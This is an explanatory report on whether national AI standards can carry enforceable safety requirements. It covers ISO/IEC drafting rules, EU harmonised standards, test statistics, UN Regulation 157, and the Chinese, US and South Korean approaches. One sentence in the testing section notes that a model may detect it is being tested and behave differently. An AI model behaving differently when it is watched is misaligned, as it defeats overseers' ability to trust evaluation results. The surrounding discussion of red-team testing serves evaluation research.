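# Whether fragmented national AI standards can carry meaningful safety requirements

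## What an AI standard is and how it comes to bind anyone

A technical standard is a published document of rules or guidance for repeated use, which lets strangers make, test or buy things in the same way. Standards set paper sizes and plug dimensions, for example. An AI standard may define terms, describe how to test a neural network, or list what a company has to do to manage the risks of the AI systems it sells.

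Expert committees outside parliaments and ministries write most AI standards, which are in principle voluntary. Governments still rely heavily on them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states its duties for "high-risk" systems (such as those used in hiring or credit scoring) in broad terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. An amending law of 2026 moved the start of those duties to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The committees are therefore still deciding much of what the law will mean in practice.

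The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, dominate international work on AI standards. In Part 2 of their Directives, the shared rules for drafting, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Its stated purpose is to help international trade and communication. Safety is one aim a committee may choose, alongside others such as compatibility between products.

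### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The force of a sentence in a standard depends on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as an objectively verifiable criterion that a user must meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that the committee considers one course of action particularly suitable but does not rule out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible.

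In ordinary English, "must" is the strongest of these words, but ISO and IEC reserve it for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the conditions in a particular country. Their example is that buildings in Japan must be earthquake-resistant because the country is seismically active. Someone who searches a standard for "must" will therefore not find its obligations.

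If a clause reads "the provider shall test the system for leaks of personal data before release", a provider that skips the test cannot truthfully claim to conform. If the clause said "should" instead of "shall", the provider could skip the test and still truthfully claim to conform. Both versions address leaks of personal data, so summaries of them might well read the same.

Even a "shall" clause binds only those who claim to follow the standard. Assessing a clause therefore means checking both what it requires of a company that follows the standard and whether anything obliges the company to follow it. A standard can be strict without having any legal force, and the law may give force to one that contains little but recommendations.

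### Standards, specifications and reports

The type of document matters as much as the verb, because ISO and IEC do not allow requirements in all of them.

ISO's main product is the International Standard, a category that includes test methods, codes of practice, guideline standards and management-system standards. (A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for what its product does.) An International Standard may contain no requirements, since a guideline standard can consist entirely of advice.

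A committee publishes a Technical Specification when it cannot yet get an International Standard approved. This can happen because there is too little support, consensus is in doubt, or the technology is still developing. A specification can contain requirements. It must not conflict with an existing International Standard, though ISO/IEC permit competing specifications on the same subject.

A Technical Report contains only information, such as survey results or an account of the state of the art. The rules do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Other types include the Publicly Available Specification, which is produced more quickly to meet urgent market needs and lapses after at most six years unless a committee converts it into another kind of document.

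One AI safety project shows why the distinction matters. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, produced a Technical Report, TR 5469, on functional safety, which here includes using AI in functions that keep equipment safe and using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. A company can learn a good deal from TR 5469, but it can neither conform to it nor fall short of it, because a Technical Report contains no requirements. In April 2023, the committee agreed to hold a ballot on a further project with almost the same title and the word "Requirements" added (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

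### The layers of standards bodies

Standards work starts at the national level, where companies, universities, public agencies and civil-society groups nominate experts to a committee organised by the national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, BSI in the United Kingdom or ANSI in the United States. The committee is often called a mirror committee because it shadows an international one. ISO's members are these national bodies, and governments and companies do not join it directly.

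Each national body then decides how far to take part in each committee. Part 1 of the Directives, now merged into a single edition for both organisations (ISO/IEC, 2026), requires participating members to vote and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment, and a national body may choose not to join a committee at all. The rules also make each national body responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in its country, and leave it to decide how to balance them.

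SC 42, formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology and first met in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, in late 2024 ANSI supplied its chair and committee manager, and the leaders of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Each country has one vote and one delegation in such a joint committee, even if different national organisations belong to ISO and IEC.

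People take part in a committee's work in two capacities, as experts and as national delegates. Experts draft the text in working groups. National bodies appoint most of them, but under the ISO/IEC rules they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. Delegates to the committee itself do represent their country, and only the head of a delegation, or someone the head designates, casts its vote in a meeting. The same company employee can serve as both expert and delegate at different stages of the same text. In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) announced that from October 2026 committees may no longer run projects without a working group.

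European bodies work alongside this structure and partly inside it. The EU recognises three standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 identifies and adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes European ones where the European market or EU law needs them. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO lets the Europeans adopt an international text in full. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, as they do for SC 42, so a German specialist may work on the same subject, with some of the same colleagues, in Berlin, in JTC 21 and in SC 42.

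Public authorities do not write these texts, even the ones they commission, and this has begun to attract official attention. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the European Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards for the EU (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

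### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard does not bind anyone by itself. ISO and IEC state this in their drafting rules and add that legislation or a contract, for example, can create an obligation by referring to the standard. Standards commonly become binding in five ways.

A legislature or regulator can make compliance with a standard compulsory by citing it in a binding rule. If the rule cites a particular edition, later revisions do not change the law, but if it cites whichever edition is current, the standards committee can change a legal duty without a vote in parliament.

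The EU's method is the **presumption of conformity**. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law, and may then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities now have to show that the company does not comply. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that chooses to satisfy the law in some other way has to prove that it complies.

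The Commission has requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. On 19 October 2026 it announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The EU also uses codes of practice, including one for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. These codes serve a similar practical purpose, but the Commission says they do not carry a presumption of conformity.

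A standard can bind suppliers through procurement, when a ministry or public hospital makes compliance a condition of its tender. A supplier that ignores the standard breaks no law, but it cannot win the contract. For a firm that depends on public contracts, this is almost as binding as a legal requirement.

A private contract can make a standard binding. A bank may require its software supplier to be certified to a standard, or an insurer may make certification a condition of cover. The requirement binds only the parties to the contract, which sets the remedies for a breach.

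When someone sues over harm, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what a careful firm would have known and done. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned committees that judges and contract partners could decide that a firm should have known and observed even content the committee meant as non-binding. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it is not. They were making a general argument about what could happen, and were not writing about AI. Still, if they are right, a "should" in a standard may become something close to a duty after an accident.

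Trade law adds pressure on governments rather than companies. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards a special status, which matters when a country wants its own product rules.

### What "fragmented" means

AI standards are fragmented in that countries write different texts, with different legal force, for the same systems. A company might sell one program for screening job applicants in three markets. In the first, the standard is mandatory and the regulator can penalise any departure from it. In the second, following the standard gives the company a legal presumption in its favour. In the third, the standard matters only if a customer asks for it or a court later considers it. The three standards may also differ on what to test, but the company's position would vary across the markets even if the wording were identical.

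To prevent differences in wording, ISO and IEC require committees to write documents that countries can adopt without change. The same rules let a committee offer several options where legislation, economies or social conditions differ. Countries can therefore adopt the same text but follow different options, so a count of adopted standards is a poor measure of agreement.

The EU prefers to rely on international standards, but it openly departed from ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI published in 2023. The European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and it asked for a new European standard. A company that sells worldwide may now need to meet the international standard for customers who ask for it and the European one for the presumption of conformity, though the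 two overlap a good deal.

Fragmentation may or may not be bad for safety, because a country that writes its own standard may require more or less than the international committee did.

People who follow this field hold two opposed expectations about what happens to a safety duty once it enters the standards system. One is that the duty shrinks to what all parties will accept. Consensus requires a committee to resolve substantial objections, and ISO/IEC tell drafters to choose only characteristics suitable for international acceptance and to take current market conditions into account. If this is right, committees are likely to change "shall" to "should" before publication and to put difficult subjects in Technical Reports.

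The other expectation is that standards make vague legal duties precise enough to enforce. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which no inspector can measure. The Commission describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications, and ISO and IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they consider them subjective. If this expectation is right, published standards should contain measures, limits and tests that the law lacks.

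A single revision can make a duty both narrower and more exact, or it can narrow one clause and make another more exact. The ISO/IEC drafting rules leave room for both effects. Under them, a committee may include only requirements that someone can verify, and it may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. If a committee wants to regulate a property of AI systems that nobody yet knows how to test, it can develop a test or leave the requirement out.

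## How to tell whether a clause is a real safety requirement

A clause can contain the word "shall" and still allow a company to release a dangerous product. Suppose a standard for medical chatbots includes the clause "The provider shall establish a process for assessing the reliability of the system." A provider could write such a process, follow it, find that its chatbot recommends a wrong dose in one answer out of ten, and still meet the clause if it sells the chatbot anyway.

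Six questions help a reader find gaps of this kind:

1. Is the verb binding? In ISO and IEC documents only "shall" creates a requirement.
2. Does the duty concern the system, or only the organisation? The grammatical subject is a clue but not proof. "The provider shall keep the system's error rate below 1%" names the provider, yet the system has to perform.
3. Who sets the limit, the standard or the company? If a system "shall meet the accuracy criteria defined by the organisation", the organisation can choose criteria that its product already meets.
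4. Is there a repeatable test? Two competent laboratories that test the same version should reach the same verdict. For that they need a definition of failure, a rule for choosing the test inputs, a number of runs and a pass mark. They do not need identical outputs, since many AI systems answer the same question differently each time.
5. Can an outsider check the evidence? Someone who does not work for the company needs at least the full results, and preferably access to the system.
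6. Does failure stop release? If not, the company can record a bad result and carry on.

The answers to all six questions are rarely in one sentence. The test may be in another clause or standard, and the rule on release may be in a law, so a fair reading includes whatever the clause refers to. If a question is still unanswered, a company can usually use that gap to comply without making its product any safer.

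### The European Commission's checklist

The European Commission assesses harmonised standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and it told the European Ombudsman that it will use the same criteria for the AI Act. Three of these criteria are similar to the questions above. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which counts against letting each company set its own limit. Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it.

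The criterion about products cannot apply literally to every AI Act standard, because the Act also requires providers to run a quality management system, which EN 18286 covers. The criteria that the Commission described to the Ombudsman also do not deal with release, and a provider whose system fails a harmonised standard may still try to show compliance another way.

Another criterion is that drafters should not repeat legal requirements unsuitably. A committee that cannot agree on an accuracy figure can copy the Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy into the standard, which then adds nothing to the law.

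Committees often fall short of these criteria. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a set of slides for officers of their technical committees, lists the four main reasons assessors found drafts non-compliant between January 2024 and November 2025. Two are room for arbitrary choices and unsuitable tests, and the other two concern the annex that links each clause to the law. The list covers harmonised standards in general, so the difficulty is not specific to AI. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI Act standards in February 2025, it also found problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

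The slides give an example of a clear requirement: a slicing machine "shall not exceed an emission sound pressure level of 70 dB(A)". The word "shall" makes the requirement mandatory, it applies to the machine, and the standard sets the limit. But even this sentence is incomplete on its own, because a noise reading depends on where the microphone is and what the machine is slicing.

The checklist became mandatory in October 2023 for harmonised standards that originate in Europe, but it is only "strongly recommended" where ISO or IEC leads the drafting, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023). An international committee can therefore write most of a standard before anyone checks it against these criteria.

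### Turning "appropriate reliability" into a number

A committee could rewrite "The system shall have an appropriate level of reliability" as something an inspector can use. For the chatbot, it might write: "The system shall recommend a wrong dose in fewer than 0.1% of dosing questions, shown with 95% confidence on independent questions drawn at random from its declared use. The provider shall not release a version that has not passed." The standard would also have to define a wrong dose, for instance as one outside the range in a named reference work.

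If a system's true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, it has a 0.999 chance of passing one test and a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing all n independent tests. The committee wants such a system to pass them all no more than 5% of the time, so it needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so a system must pass 2,995 tests without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. A limit of 1% requires 299 tests, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. Making the limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests.

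"95% confidence" means that the test procedure would pass a system at or above the limit at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

Good systems can fail this test too. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would get through 2,995 questions without a failure only about 22% of the time. Companies on a committee will reasonably object to this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends setting limits in advance on both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. A committee can reject fewer good systems by allowing a few failures in a longer test. For example, allowing one failure in about 4,740 questions gives the same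 95% confidence and raises this chatbot's chance of passing to about 31%.

The clause also needs a rule about repeated attempts. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing, and submits whichever one passes. Its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The confidence level in the clause no longer holds, even though every test was honest and repeatable. The standard should require the company to report every attempt, or make the pass threshold stricter for each new one.

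### What the number leaves out

The most serious omission is any account of how the test differs from ordinary use. A system with no failures on one population of questions could still have any failure rate on another, unless someone can justify treating the two as alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A standard therefore has to specify where its test questions come from, although the comparison does not show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary use.

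Test questions are also not fully independent. Writers often produce them in families of ten or twenty variations on one template, and a system that handles one variation will probably handle the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. As a rough guide, 2,995 questions are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, which support a limit of about 0.34% rather than 0.1%.

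The failure rate a company reports depends on what it counts. Kaur describes Anthropic's safety disclosure for its Claude 2 model, in which testers found that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. Across nine public safety disclosures for leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of tests, so outsiders often cannot calculate a failure rate themselves.

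A single failure rate counts a slightly high dose the same as a lethal one. Under the 0.1% limit, a chatbot that answers a million dosing questions a day could give almost 1,000 wrong doses a day and still comply. The committee could set a separate limit for lethal errors, say one in 100,000, but proving that a chatbot meets it would take 299,572 tests with no lethal errors.

Testing of this kind does not work for the rarest harms. Kaur considers an evaluator who can run 100,000 independent tests and wants to tell a system with a certain failure rate from one with half that rate. Once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, passing every test less than doubles the odds that the system is the safer one. Kaur concludes that for such harms people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can do better than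 a fixed list of prompts, provided that their methods succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. However, a hundred probes by one expert count as a single trial if each builds on the last.

Unlike a slicing machine, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The test result can then be wrong even if it is repeatable and open to outsiders.

The chatbot clause also covers only the failure the committee thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The idea comes from ecology, where a naturalist may want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The bound falls as testing goes on and new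 kinds of failure become scarcer, and the developer stops testing when it drops below a chosen threshold. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence calculation.

This could become a requirement on the system: "the probability of a new kind of failure shall be below 1%". But someone has to choose the threshold and decide when two failures are of the same kind. A company that groups failures broadly will soon stop finding new kinds. The standard would have to specify both, or the company would again be setting its own limit.

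### A performance requirement in force: automated lane keeping

Vehicle regulators have written clauses for automated systems that do well on all six questions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that stay in their lane and control their speed on motorway-type roads without further driver input. Although it is a binding regulation rather than a voluntary standard, it shows what a performance requirement for software can look like. The original version entered into force in January 2021, and the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties.

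One clause deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system "shall avoid a collision" if the time to collision is greater than

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The time to collision is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Under the clause, it is measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The clause applies only if the intruding car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

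Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves into its lane. The relative speed is 10 m/s, so the time-to-collision threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 11.8 m. If the other car cuts in 15 m ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the automated car has to avoid the crash. If it cuts in 10 m ahead, the time is 1.0 second and this clause does not require avoidance, though the system must still try to reduce the danger.

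The formula is simple physics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to lose 10 m/s of relative speed, and it closes another 3.5 m in the 0.35 seconds before braking starts, which gives the 11.8 m. Anyone can dispute the two constants, for example by arguing that a good system should react faster, and everyone will know what the disagreement is about, which isn't true of a dispute over "appropriate reliability".

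The same regulation contains a process clause, under which the manufacturer must show that it has effective processes for managing safety throughout the product's life. The two compare as follows:

| Question | Cut-in clause | Safety-management clause |
|---|---|---|
| Is the verb binding? | Yes, "shall" | Yes, "shall" |
| System or organisation? | The activated system | The manufacturer |
| Who sets the limit? | The regulation, by formula | Nobody in advance; the assessor judges what is "effective" |
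| Is there a repeatable test? | Yes, on a track, with recorded settings | No, an audit |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, the approval authority or its technical service runs or witnesses the test | Yes, the authority examines the manufacturer's evidence |
| Does failure stop release? | The vehicle type does not get approval | The authority can withhold approval |

The authority chooses the speeds, gaps and targets for each test. The regulation alone sets the pass mark, and its requirements apply to any combination of settings within the system's operating range. A manufacturer therefore cannot prepare for a known list of cases the way an AI developer can for a public benchmark.

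The regulation is less exact where it forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", a phrase as open as anything in the AI Act. Regulators narrowed it with models of driver behaviour. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two models that separate preventable from unpreventable situations for three types of motorway event. Regulators could therefore keep a broad duty and attach numbers to the parts they knew how to measure.

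### The case for process clauses

Regulation No. 157 could use a formula because its subject is narrow. Pedestrians and cyclists may not use the roads in question, a barrier separates oncoming traffic, and only a few things commonly go wrong. The same UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said these rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

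A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The law firm Sidley contrasts it with a single bright-line performance metric in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer still faces outside checks. Its safety management system must undergo an audit, and its test environments, including simulations, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

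The best evidence for process clauses is that the regulators chose them even though they already knew how to write a formula. A driverless taxi in a city meets far more kinds of hazard than a car on a motorway, and a list of tests would miss most of them. General AI standards have to cover an even wider range. A wrong dose, an unfair rejection of a job applicant and a leaked password can't be measured in the same unit, so a committee writing one standard for all AI systems can hardly set one failure rate for them.

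The new approach could also make it much harder for an outsider to tell how strict a requirement is. A 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation No. 157 if it is approved under the driverless rules. A manufacturer could then replace the cut-in formula with its own argument, which might be stricter or laxer than the formula.

The other main argument for process clauses is that nobody yet measures many AI properties well. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Where designers defined what their benchmark measured, almost half of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness"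 as one example. A clause requiring a score of 90% on a harmlessness benchmark would have a binding verb, a limit and a test, but the committee that wrote it might still not know whether the products that passed were harmless.

A repeatable test is not enough to make a clause a real safety requirement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure. A badly chosen numerical threshold may be worse than none, because companies will train their systems to reach it and buyers will trust the result.

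These are good reasons not to invent numbers, but they do not justify every process clause. People can still count wrong doses even though measures of "harmlessness" are weak. And if no one can measure a property reliably, neither can the company, so requiring it to "assess" the property hides the problem without solving it.

### Which kind to use

A performance requirement is the right choice when people know the hazard, can agree on what counts as a failure, and can test for it under conditions close to real use. The hazard also has to be common enough to show up in a practical number of tests. Wrong doses, leaks of personal data planted for the test, and failures to stop on command all seem to meet these conditions in a product with a defined use. Such requirements belong mainly in standards for particular sectors or products, where a committee can say what the system is for.

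A process clause is better for work that no single test can complete, such as looking for hazards specific to one hospital, investigating incidents, or deciding when an update requires new tests. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, mostly covers this kind of work. For rare catastrophic harms, where even 100,000 tests without a failure show little, a committee has to rely on a safety case that draws on several kinds of evidence.

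The strength of a process clause depends heavily on who judges the result. A vehicle authority can reject a manufacturer's safety case and withhold approval. No comparable authority reviews most AI products before release, and a private auditor paid by the company may have less reason to reject its safety case.

Committees can write stronger process clauses than they usually settle for. The medical chatbot standard could require the provider to set a maximum failure rate for each serious hazard before testing starts, have an independent body approve those limits and the test plan, give that body every result, and hold back any version that exceeds a limit. The committee would not have to agree on any of the limits itself, and the provider whose chatbot gets one dose in ten wrong could no longer sell it as conforming unless the independent body had approved a limit that high.

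## Choosing a national route: mandatory standards, voluntary frameworks and laws that cite standards

A clause can do well on all six questions and still protect nobody if companies are free to ignore it. To get companies to follow it, a government can issue a mandatory standard, publish a voluntary framework and hope they adopt it, or pass a law that sets general duties and leaves the detail to standards or official guidance, as the EU does. China, the United States and South Korea favor different routes, though each combines several.

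### China: a compulsory label and a recommended pass rate

China has mandatory national standards, whose codes begin with GB, and recommended ones, whose codes begin with GB/T. Mandatory standards have almost the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates and comments on one of them. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity, is involved in both kinds.

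The mandatory standard that Geopolitechs translated, GB 45438-2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. Four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules behind it in March 2025, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The rules put into practice labelling duties already in Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

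The standard sets exact requirements. The height of the text in an image label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, so a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel image needs letters at least 54 pixels high. A video must open with a label that stays on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The file's metadata must name the company that generated the content and give the item a unique number.

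Geopolitechs' English version uses "should" in these clauses. This is probably the translator's choice rather than a sign of a weaker requirement, because the standard is mandatory and translators render 应 (*yīng*), the usual Chinese word for a requirement, as either "shall" or "should". Readers who compare national standards in translation can easily confuse requirements with recommendations.

Anyone with an image editor can check the 54 pixels. But the label only shows where the content came from, and a correctly labelled chatbot can still recommend the wrong dose. The hidden label is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy the original file's metadata, and the standard permits but does not require watermarks inside the content.

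China sets its threshold for safe output in a recommended standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. Clause 5.2 a) requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. An earlier TC260 document, available in translation as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already defined a pass rate in terms of 31 risks, so the national standard kept this measure from the committee's guidance. More than half of the 41 organisations that drafted the final text are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

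The 10% failure rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, and the standard describes its test questions as covering all the listed risks, not as a sample of ordinary use. Users should therefore see far fewer failures than one in ten, so the rate is less lax than it sounds.

An appendix explains how to run the test:

1. The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks concerning political content, violence and discrimination gets at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 gets at least 20.
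2. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank.
3. Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, judges the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn in the same way.
4. The model passes if both checks give a rate of 90% or more.

The appendix also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, with at least 300 test questions drawn for each. The 5% limit means a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

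The sample is large enough to catch a clearly worse model. If the true pass rate is 88%, the model has about a 3% chance of reaching 900 out of 1,000 in the human check. At 89% the chance is about 17%, and at 90% it is slightly more than half. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was above 90% would have to require at least 916 passes.

The larger weakness is that the clause pools all the risks into one rate. For medical services, the list includes answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge, which presumably covers a wrong dose. A bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 20 on that risk, so a medical chatbot could get all 20 wrong, pass everything else and score 99%. The standard sets no minimum for accuracy in general and only requires companies to use "technical measures" to improve it.

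Two laboratories could also disagree about the same answer, because the 31 risks include harming the national image and violating business ethics, and the appendix leaves the assessor to write the rules for recognising them. Much of the list concerns political control of speech, so a high pass rate is only partly evidence of safety. The standard suggests that companies train their models on a bank of risky test questions, but does not require a different bank for the final assessment.

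This standard has more force than its "recommended" label suggests. According to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require such services to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, so an official can use the 90% figure when deciding whether a chatbot may reach the public. It is less clear how firmly officials apply it. In a note to the English translation, editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

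### United States: a framework without limits

The United States has no counterpart to GB/T 45654. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes good outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

The outcome closest to a safety requirement is Measure 2.6, which concerns the AI system itself and not only paperwork. The developer regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that it is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it fails safely when it operates beyond what it knows. But NIST states that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so the chatbot company from the previous section could set its tolerance at one wrong dose in ten and argue that it had achieved the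 outcome. The framework also advises developers to stop development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, but the company decides which risks are unacceptable.

Laws can still give the framework legal effect. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. A text without limits can then protect a company in court, and NIST can change the terms of that protection by publishing a new version. (Other states have passed laws aimed at the most capable models.)

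Federal policy has long favoured industry-written standards. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration kept the Risk Management Framework but told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. NIST plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies. NIST is mainly worried here about commercial fragmentation, in which agents cannot work with one another's systems and customers hold back from using them as a result.

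NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the initiative and tests advanced models. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), which may determine which systems later federal rules cover.

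CAISSI's technical work is moving towards better measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft to public comment on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack. Earlier that month, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has also launched an evaluation programme that grades models on data it keeps private, so companies cannot easily train their models on the questions. None of these projects sets a pass mark, but a committee would struggle to set a sensible one without this work.

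The centre's independence is in doubt. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift came out about two weeks later, so publication has not stopped entirely.

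The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. It finalised the text in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). While the text is secret, outsiders cannot apply any of the six questions to it or tell whether a model that "passed" met a limit or merely took part.

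### South Korea: legal duties that a ministry fills in

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires transparency for generative AI and risk management for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care, hiring and lending. A presidential decree and the Ministry of Science and ICT's notices and guidelines provide most of the detail. Standards play a smaller role. The Act asks companies to try to obtain certification for high-impact systems and tells public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy.

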